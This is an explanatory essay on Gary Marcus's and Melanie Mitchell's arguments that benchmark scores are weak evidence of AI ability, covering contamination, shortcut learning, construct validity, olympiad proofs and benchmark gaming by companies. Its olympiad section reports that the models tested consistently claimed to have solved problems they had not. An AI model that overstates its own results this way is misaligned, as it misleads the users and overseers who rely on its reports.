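# Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell on why benchmark scores are weak evidence of AI capability

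## What a benchmark score is taken to show, and why Marcus and Mitchell object

AI researchers and companies measure progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. People use the scores to compare AI systems with one another and often with humans. Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell argue that a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a system has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Their reasons overlap a good deal, but they draw different conclusions.

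Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. She has worked on abstraction and analogy-making since around 1990, when she and Douglas Hofstadter published a computer model of how people make analogies. She wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) and writes a column for *Science* as well as a newsletter. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. He founded and ran Geometric Intelligence, a company that Uber later bought, and has written six books on AI and cognitive science. He publishes much of his criticism of current AI in his newsletter.

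### From a score to an ability

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), for example, is a benchmark of 1,000 puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the second grid results from applying the same unstated rule to the first. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, with ten possible colors per cell. Mitchell reproduces one of these puzzles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, her write-up of a keynote lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. That puzzle has three demonstration pairs, and the rule is roughly to cut out whatever lies inside the largest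 rectangle.

A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell in the answer is right, and the score is the percentage of puzzles solved. So a solver who works out the rule but gets one cell wrong receives no credit for that puzzle, and one who reaches the right grid by a wrong rule receives full credit.

Chollet argued that ARC could measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". He built the puzzles from ideas that people pick up early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. A 2024 contest offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of a private set of puzzles, and the best entry solved about 54%. Soon afterwards Chollet tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on a different set of 100 puzzles. It scored 76% with little computation and 88% with a lot. People average 64% on a somewhat easier set.

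The argument that o3 has humanlike fluid intelligence is that it scores well on a test named for that ability, and therefore has the ability. Marcus and Mitchell rarely dispute that the system scores well. They object to inferring the ability from the score, which requires the usually unstated premise that a high score is hard to get without the ability. This is often a fair assumption for human test-takers.

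### Exams built for people

The assumption became harder to maintain in March 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and reported its scores on exams written for humans. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. GPT-4 also reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination and earned the top grade in Advanced Placement biology, a college-level course for high-school students. OpenAI was fairly careful about what this meant, claiming "human-level performance" on the exams in its summary but calling the model "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

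In her July column in *Science*, *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) agreed that the results were impressive and would be extraordinary in a human. But she gave three reasons for not reading them as a sign of human-level intelligence.

Her first reason is data contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI had searched the training data for passages matching its test questions, but Mitchell pointed out that this method misses questions that are nearly the same. She also cited outside evidence that GPT-4 had seen some of its coding problems before. OpenAI acknowledged that a minority of the exam problems had appeared in training. It ran each exam again without those problems and reported the lower of the two scores.

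The second is robustness, meaning that a system stays accurate when a question changes in ways that should not matter. A Wharton business school professor had reported that ChatGPT did very well on questions from his final exam. Mitchell took a question on which he had given ChatGPT an A+, wrote another that tested the same concept in different words, and got an incoherent reply. Microsoft researchers had offered a physical-reasoning test as evidence that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence", but the model failed badly on Mitchell's variant of it. These two single trials show that a model can answer one question correctly and fail a close variant, but not how often this happens.

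Her third reason is that some benchmarks have flaws that allow shortcut learning, where a system reaches correct answers through accidental patterns in the test items instead of through the intended concept. She gave two examples that she has since used often in her writing on the subject.

In one example, a neural network learned to sort photographs of skin lesions accurately into malignant and benign. But doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler, and photographs of benign ones mostly did not, so the network learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay for *The Yale Review*, Mitchell writes that the network relied on the ruler only "in part". The case establishes that the network used this shortcut, but it is weaker evidence of how much the network's accuracy depended on it.

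The other example, from Niven and Kao (2019), has much better numbers. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* examines a test in which each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two possible background assumptions, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do. BERT, an early language model, chose correctly 77% of the time in its best run, compared with 80% for people without training in the task.

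Niven and Kao then removed the claim and the reason and trained BERT on the two assumptions alone. This left no argument to understand, but BERT still reached 71% by picking up on particular words. In 64% of all the items, only one of the two assumptions contained a word such as "not", and choosing that one was right 61% of the time. Finally, Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim reversed, which also reversed the correct answer, so that these words appeared equally often in right and wrong choices. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as random guessing.

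Mitchell's summary of this study needs two small corrections. She describes the original result as human-level, but 77% was the best of 20 runs (the median was 71%), and people with training got 91%. And "not" could hardly have produced the result by itself, since it pointed to the right answer only 52% of the time on the test portion of the data. BERT was combining many weak cues, which is if anything more worrying, because nobody would find such a combination by reading the questions. Still, BERT is far smaller than GPT-4. The experiment shows that a near-human score can come entirely from shortcuts, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4's bar exam score did.

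The three problems are connected by the fact that exams were written for people. An examiner can assume that a human candidate has not memorized a huge library of text related to the questions, and that a candidate who answers correctly can apply the same understanding to a new case. Human memory and learning make these assumptions safe, so the examiner doesn't have to check them. Mitchell argues that neither is yet safe for AI systems. GPT-4's own results include a small example. It scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, but only 30 on the AMC 10, the version for younger students. The difference is only a handful of questions, so it is weak evidence, but a teacher would find the same scores puzzling in a student.

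Mitchell's remedy comes from developmental psychology, where researchers have long had to study what small children understand without taking their answers at face value. Following the cognitive scientist Michael Frank, she wants testers to give several versions of each item and to vary the underlying concept systematically. In one case she describes, a researcher gave GPT-4 a set of 40 "false-belief" tasks, which psychologists use to see whether a child grasps that other people can be mistaken. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", reads the label and cannot see inside, and GPT-4 has to say what she believes is in it. GPT-4 solved nearly all the tasks, and the researcher concluded that it had a theory of mind, an understanding of what others believe and want. A second team repeated the tests with controlled variations and concluded that the model was relying on "shallow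 heuristics". That team also warned against drawing conclusions from anecdotal examples, which applies equally to Mitchell's own two trials.

### Tests named after abilities

In April 2024 a *Nature* headline said that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. The story was based on Stanford University's annual AI Index, which showed AI systems scoring near or above humans on benchmarks for abilities such as reading comprehension and image classification. Mitchell (2024), in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, replied in her newsletter with what she called a mantra, that beating humans on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them at that ability. She also raised a problem that her *Science* column had not treated separately. A system that has never seen the test questions may still have seen many similar ones and may answer by interpolating between them,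 which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. This is harder to rule out than plain contamination because a search for copied questions won't find it.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI programmers gave parts of their programs labels like "UNDERSTAND" and then took the label as evidence of what the part did. He called such labels wishful mnemonics, and suggested that a more honest programmer would call the part "G0034" and see whether they could persuade anyone that it had something to do with understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the term to benchmarks. When machines beat the human scores on tests with names like the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", news outlets ran headlines about computers outperforming people at understanding language. The human scores typically came from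 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

McDermott's trick of replacing a suggestive name with a meaningless one also works on benchmarks. "o3 scored 88% on G0034" is true and interests people who work on that benchmark, but it supports no conclusion about intelligence until someone shows what else a system that scores well on G0034 can do.

That person would have to show that the test has what psychologists call construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is meant to measure. In Mitchell's example, the construct is analogical reasoning, and a benchmark for it is valid to the extent that its scores predict how well a system reasons by analogy elsewhere. Validity therefore depends on who takes the test as well as on the questions. The bar exam may be a decent guide to which law graduates will cope with legal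 work but a poor guide to which language models will.

Mitchell goes further and holds that most AI benchmarks lack construct validity because they predict real-world performance badly. Her support is mainly by example. In *Jagged Intelligence* she recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Ten years later there is a shortage of them. But as she also notes, a job is more than a collection of separate tasks, so a system could be excellent at reading scans and still replace nobody. The shortage is therefore good evidence against forecasting employment from benchmarks, but weaker evidence that the benchmarks mismeasured how well systems read scans.

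### The 2026 dispute over general intelligence

The largest conclusion drawn from test scores is that AI has reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) drew it in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* that February. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego, and Erika Johnson, writing for the university, set out their case. They define general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They reject other requirements that critics often assume without stating. They argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, since no human knows everything. They say it doesn't require a humanlike brain or a body either. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and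 synthesized speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence.

The remaining evidence falls into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In 2025, a separate group at San Diego ran a Turing test, in which people chat by text and guess whether the other party is human. Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next level is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and colleagues hold that language models have reached the first two levels, and that we judge each other's intelligence in the same way. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

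Marcus replied with two colleagues, in a short letter to *Nature* and at greater length in his newsletter. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that claims like this one confuse benchmark scores, which are often gameable, with flexibility in the real world. They say AGI originally meant competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people who declare it achieved have substituted an easier definition without saying so. They also say companies increasingly train systems on the benchmarks themselves or on synthetic data resembling them, so scores rise faster than usefulness. Finally, they argue that very different processes can produce the same behavior. In a 1964 experiment they cite, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do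 so with photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that this implies abstraction or flexible reasoning.

The pigeon example also gives the other side some support, since sorting new pictures correctly is a form of generalization, if a narrow one. The economic evidence in the essay is less direct than it looks. It includes the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that is a forecast, and it depends on how businesses adopt the technology as well as on what the technology can do. The argument about gaming is stronger, at least against any single test. It is less convincing against the range of evidence that Chen and colleagues cite, because a trick that works on one exam is unlikely to help with conversation, olympiad problems and doctoral-level science all at once. Training on material resembling all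 of those tests might help, though, and Mitchell's point about examiners is relevant to that possibility. When we judge other people by their behavior, we already know roughly how people learn and how little they can memorize.

Some of the disagreement is over what "general intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues ask whether language models match an individual human, while Marcus and his co-authors ask whether they meet a standard of reliability under novelty. A system could meet the first standard but not the second. In a different reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) proposes to settle the question without any tests. Vannacci argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain what they do, and that proof of general intelligence would need behavior which that mechanism cannot fully explain. Taken strictly, this standard would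 exclude every computer program, however capable, because a program's behavior always follows from its mechanism.

### Where the two critics part

Mitchell objects mainly to the method of evaluation, which she thinks can understate ability as well as overstate it. She borrows from cognitive science the distinction between performance, the observed score, and competence, the underlying ability the score is meant to reveal. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months do not look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think the babies do know, but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements. Machines can be underrated in the same way. Mitchell's own group found models that could state the rule of a visual puzzle but failed to draw the answer. She writes that the field needs "more rigorous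 evaluation methods" in place of ever harder benchmarks.

Marcus is defending a theory that language models are systems that approximate human output statistically, and he treats their failures as evidence for it. He concludes that they are the wrong route to general intelligence, and correct proofs of open mathematical problems do not change his assessment. Mitchell sometimes comes close to this view, as when she writes in *Jagged Intelligence* that the unevenness of current systems "arguably results from the intrinsic limitations" of language models. But in the same essay she credits AI with olympiad gold medals and with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and she treats the nature of these systems' intelligence as still unknown. If a language model did well in a properly controlled experiment, Mitchell would have the kind of evidence she has been asking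 for, but Marcus would still want to know whether the ability held up outside the laboratory.

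## Test questions that models have already seen

Data contamination is the simplest way for a benchmark score to mislead. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model memorized the answers to 30 of them in training. If it gets 60% of the other 70 right, or 42 questions, it scores 72%, although its accuracy on new questions is 60%. In general, a model that has memorized a share *m* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right scores *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. Memorizing therefore adds *m*(1 − *a*), which shrinks as the model gets better. The 30 leaked questions add 27 points for a model that gets 10% of new questions right, but only 1.5 points for one that gets 95% right.

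OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for test questions by looking for three random 50-character strings from each question. Mitchell faulted this search for missing near-copies. For example, a test might ask how many ways five people can sit around a round table (24, if only their order matters). A web page that solves the same problem for five knights at a circular banquet gives away the answer, but it may not share any 50-character string with the test question.

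With approximate retrieval, a model doesn't need to have seen the exact question. Suppose the test asks about six people, and no page in the training data does. A model that has seen many seating problems can still put the new number into the usual formula and answer 120. A student who knew the formula would do the same, so we can't learn much about either from the right answer. A more revealing question adds a condition, such as two of the five people refusing to sit together. The answer is then 12, but a system that only recognizes the familiar form will probably still answer 24.

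Even experts find the boundary between retrieval and real ability blurry. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum proposed by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, a model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other end, it recombines known results and techniques in ways that can count as legitimate research.

In her *Science* column, Mitchell cited evidence comparing GPT-4's results on coding problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ended. In the best-known version of this test, the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. It solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones. If age had made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would be on older problems would be about 1 in 185,000, so luck isn't a plausible explanation. The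 recent problems may have been somewhat harder, though. The result fits memorization and approximate retrieval about equally well, since old contest problems have been discussed online for years.

### The 2025 olympiad

The best protection against contamination is to use questions written after training ended. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) did this in *Proof or Bluff?*, giving leading models the six problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 19–20, 2025 within hours of the contest. Each problem requires a full written proof worth up to seven points. Models were already scoring close to top human competitors on contests that check only a final number, and the team wanted to see whether they could also write proofs. Experts graded the answers. The first six models tested were o3-mini, o1-pro, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none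 scored above 5%, or about two points out of 42.

In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Davis and Marcus (2025) presented this as what happens when testers minimize the chance of data leakage, their term for contamination. (Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who often writes with Marcus.) But the study differed from earlier tests in two ways, since its problems were new and required proofs. The low scores show that these models couldn't write olympiad proofs, but not how much contamination had inflated scores elsewhere.

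Davis and Marcus were less worried by the low scores than by how the models failed. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but according to the study "all evaluated LLMs consistently claimed to have solved the problems". Davis and Marcus wrote that the important challenge was to get the models to say "I give up". They made an exception for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which may fail to find a proof but can't present a wrong one as correct, because a separate program can check the proofs they write.

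The AI researcher Lucas Nestler accused the team on social media of faking its results and posted o3's proof for the second problem, which Davis and Marcus showed was invalid. The economist Kevin Bryan made a more serious objection there, about how the team had prompted the models. Davis and Marcus agreed that better prompts often help, but they wanted evidence that they would help here, and added that high-school contestants don't have to be told to think hard.

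Better models soon settled most of this argument. Petrov and colleagues later tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 25% on the same problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that in July 2025, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Those problems were new too, so memorized answers can't explain the result. Practice may explain part of it, though human contestants also train for olympiads. According to Scientific American (2025), a three-person team at OpenAI had spent a few months training a model to reason for hours and write proofs, with the olympiad as its target.

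In remarks collected in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Davis found DeepMind's gold-medal proofs smooth enough to paste into a textbook, and OpenAI's more like an informal talk by an unpracticed speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. He noted that earlier language models had written just as elegantly "whether correct or incorrect". A reader therefore can't judge such a proof by its style, a danger he and Marcus had pointed to in April.

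In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, ran a test close to the one they had asked for. It gave five systems ten problems and deducted points for wrong answers, so a system that was unsure would score better by submitting nothing. Thirty experts graded the anonymized solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, a system built on top of it, solved nine. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. The strongest models can now mostly write proofs, but at least one recent system still submits bad ones when it should submit nothing.

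### Undisclosed preparation

In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate* (2025), Marcus criticizes what companies leave out when they announce scores. His main example is the ARC score of at least 76% that OpenAI announced for its o3 preview in December 2024. In April 2025 the ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested the models that OpenAI had actually released. Its co-founder Mike Knoop reported that the highest setting kept timing out, and that fewer than half of the puzzles had returned a result when a budget of over $50,000 ran out. The best stable score was 56%, from a medium setting. Marcus wrote that he was getting "Theranos vibes", a reference to the blood-testing company that faked its results.

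The ARC Prize offered a less sinister explanation, that the released versions of o3 all used less computing power than the preview. It had also disclosed in December that OpenAI trained the preview on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, which Chollet published for that purpose. BusinessGhana reported a similar discrepancy on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, where the December score of over 25% probably came from a version of o3 that used more computing power. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in the livestream that OpenAI got this score with "aggressive test-time compute settings".

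Marcus was right that customers couldn't buy the advertised performance. But that is weak evidence that the December score was false, because the ARC Prize had run that test itself.

His complaint about FrontierMath is stronger. Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owned the original 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the solutions except those to a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. In a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch says OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, but outsiders had to rely on that agreement without knowing about it.

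Marcus also wrote that Meta "appears to have just juiced some benchmarks". That April, Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. It ranked second, but Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one to the public. Meta's announcement called the entry experimental, though the Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained on test sets. The Arena has no answer key to leak, but *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* points out that developers can still skew its results by training on prompts that come up there repeatedly.

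Epoch AI compared the scores that companies reported on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs and found no significant differences. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. This is good evidence against misreporting on that test, but it doesn't show whether the scores are inflated by contamination, which would raise both figures equally.

A larger gap appeared in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC series, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the organization's standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and, in this case, lets it carry notes forward. ProofCouncil's two extra problems suggest that harnesses can affect scores a great deal, so neither figure means much without a description of the setup.

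### Unpublished problems in 2026

By autumn 2026 the best models did extremely well on problems whose answers nobody had published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 such problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 without web search and 49 with it. No model solved the remaining problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve and involved some wordplay.

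Some of the experts had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked. But by the formula from the start of this section, if Astra's real accuracy were 60%, it would need to have memorized about 47 or 48 of the 50 answers to score 98%. Errors in the experts' own solutions are more direct evidence against a leak. The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors. A model repeating leaked solutions would have repeated those errors.

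Approximate retrieval is harder to dismiss. Many contributors made their problems by changing some parameters in a calculation from a recent paper, and the models did almost as well without web search as with it. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. One problem was to adapt a published calculation about a black string from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is the kind of mistake to expect from approximate retrieval. Astra adapted them correctly. It may well have started from remembered formulas, but a physicist would too, and these problems mostly test the ability to adapt known methods. Chandra and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to choosing good research questions, where they find current models weak.

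FrontierMath allows a comparison between problems that OpenAI had and problems it didn't. The first version of Tier 4, the hardest part, had 48 private problems. OpenAI had 28 of them with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had memorized answers, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on them, solving 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of those it didn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, 52% against 42%, but neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference is statistically significant. The held-back Tier 4 problems may be easier, but these results show no sign of a large benefit from access.

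GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026, up from a best score of about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a revision in June 2026 that corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 41 private and 2 public. A score of 97.6% matches 40 out of 41, so it appears to cover the problems Epoch held back. Even if all seven removed problems came from that group, at least 13 of them remain, and Astra missed at most one. Unless OpenAI's access has widened, Astra can solve these problems without having seen them.

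The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reports that Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that every earlier model had failed. The mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts and that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. That is evidence against a shortcut, but it would be weaker evidence against memorization if this was one of the problems OpenAI had.

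Contamination can therefore explain a good part of a score like GPT-4's on old coding problems and could easily account for a lead of a few points on a public test. It can't explain the olympiad gold medals and is a very poor explanation of Astra's near-perfect scores on unpublished problems. Marcus and Mitchell can still question how far those scores generalize, but they need an argument other than leaked answers.

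### What flawed benchmarks can still rank

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems who has a new book on benchmarks, accepts most of the standard criticisms of them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews such criticisms from about 100 studies. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarizes his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but fixable. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers broke the statistical rules for using test data and still made progress.

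His explanation is that benchmarks ranked models well even when the scores were unreliable. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind many of the advances of the 2010s. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* recounts that Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. Hardt gives a more extreme case in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main models of that period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

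Hardt doesn't think this carries over automatically to language models. The ImageNet models all trained on the same data, but each language model trains on its own enormous collection of text, and some have trained more than others on the kind of task in the test. A weaker model can then rank higher because of that extra training. He proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to do this without separate training data. Models as released ranked quite differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, but their rankings were much more consistent after equal training.

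Equal practice makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't address the question Marcus and Mitchell ask. It can also raise every model's score, which makes the score an even worse guide to what a model can do unprepared. A buyer can use a reliable ranking to tell which of two models is better at a kind of task, but not whether either has the ability the test is named after.

Rankings are also unreliable at the very top, where companies compete. Hardt points out that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models to the list can change the order of the leaders. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs. Neighboring systems in the top ten differed by less than the errors in the benchmark's own tests, so a one-place lead there is almost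 no evidence that one system is better than the next.

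## Right answers reached by shortcuts

A system that takes a shortcut can correctly answer questions it has never seen, so new questions alone don't rule shortcuts out. Mitchell's 2025 lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, illustrates this with Clever Hans, a German horse that became famous in 1904 for seeming to do arithmetic, read clocks and name composers by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected the trainer of signaling the answers, but Hans could also perform when the trainer was away, and an official study that year concluded that the abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was watching for small changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping, and Pfungst made them even when he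 tried not to.

Sending the trainer away was a good check for fraud, but it couldn't show how Hans got his answers, because the other questioners presumably knew them too.

Mitchell draws six principles for testing AI from psychologists' work with animals and babies. She says testers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines. They should doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and design controls for other ways of producing the same behavior. They should also vary the test items, be curious about how a system gets its answers, and distinguish performance from competence. They should study errors and welcome negative results.

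One of her examples shows how long this can take. In 2007 researchers reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another climb a hill over one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced happily at the top only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the preference disappeared. The first group's lead author then criticized the second group's puppet scenes. In 2024 researchers at 37 laboratories tried to replicate the original result and found no significant preference. Mitchell says such exchanges are rare in AI, but she has been part of one.

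### Reordered alphabets

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat undergraduates on most of their analogy problems. Some of these problems used strings of letters, a format that Hofstadter invented. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l should change to i j k m.

The ordinary alphabet is so common online that a model might answer correctly without any general grasp of "the next one in the sequence". Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), therefore made up an alphabet with a different order. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had applied the same logic to other tasks, such as adding in base 9, where 27 + 62 makes 100. A model with a general method should do about as well in the new conditions as in the familiar ones.

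Lewis and Mitchell ran the largest version of this test, with 263 people and three GPT models, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). In one of their alphabets, b and u trade places, so it starts a, u, c, d, and b comes after t. If a u c d changes to a u c e, then q r s t should change to q r s b. A solver who still uses the ordinary alphabet will answer q r s u.

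On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse with the altered ones, especially those made of symbols instead of letters. The human advantage was smaller on harder puzzles. When the puzzle also required a further step, such as carrying a rule over from letters to numbers, people got 36% right and GPT-4 27%.

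In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models were failing at counting, not at analogy. To use an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to work out where each letter stands in a list, and language models were known to be bad at that. One of the paper's alphabets starts x y l k w b f z t and later continues j r q a h v g m. The problem shows q a h v changing to q a h m and asks the solver to change k w b f in the same way. Since m comes two places after v, the solver has to replace f with t, the letter two places after it, which gives k w b t. GPT-4 solved this problem by writing a short program to look up the positions. It did about as well as people when it could run code, and much worse when it couldn't.

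With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people, but it still got 50 of 120 puzzles wrong. In 23 of those, its answer followed a different rule that also fit the example. For instance, x k l y w might change to x y l k w in the same alphabet. The intended rule is to sort the letters, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and gives h a q r j. About the same share of human errors are of this kind, so it is a bit harsh to mark such answers, from people or GPT-4, simply as failures of reasoning.

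The comparison is also flawed because Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only its answer when it had no code, whereas with code it usually reasoned at length first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning in steps. Counting clearly mattered too, since GPT-4 got nine of ten puzzles of one type wrong after it didn't use code to measure the distance between letters. But counting probably isn't the whole explanation, because Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet, and their simplest puzzles never skip letters.

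Their best evidence comes from the three-by-three number grids that Webb's team had also used. The solver fills in the missing entry, which was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify where the gap was, so misreading the question doesn't explain the drop. It may have been continuing a sequence, which works only when the gap comes last. Replacing the digits with symbols, however, made almost no difference to people's accuracy or GPT-4's.

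In the University of Amsterdam's *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), Lewis and Mitchell conclude that GPT models "often rely on superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension." That is fair for these models when they answer without intermediate steps, but it is weak evidence about later models, which reason at length before they answer.

### Correct grids and the rules behind them

Altering a puzzle can show that a system's method fails, but not what the method was. In the ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues asked models for both the output grid and the rule they had used, stated in words. ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC, with 160 puzzles on 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 tasks. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received the grids as rows of digits, one digit per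 color.

With code tools and medium reasoning effort, o3 got 76% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But when the team read the rules that came with the correct grids, about 27% of o3's rules either missed the intended idea or didn't fit the examples at all, compared with about 7% of people's.

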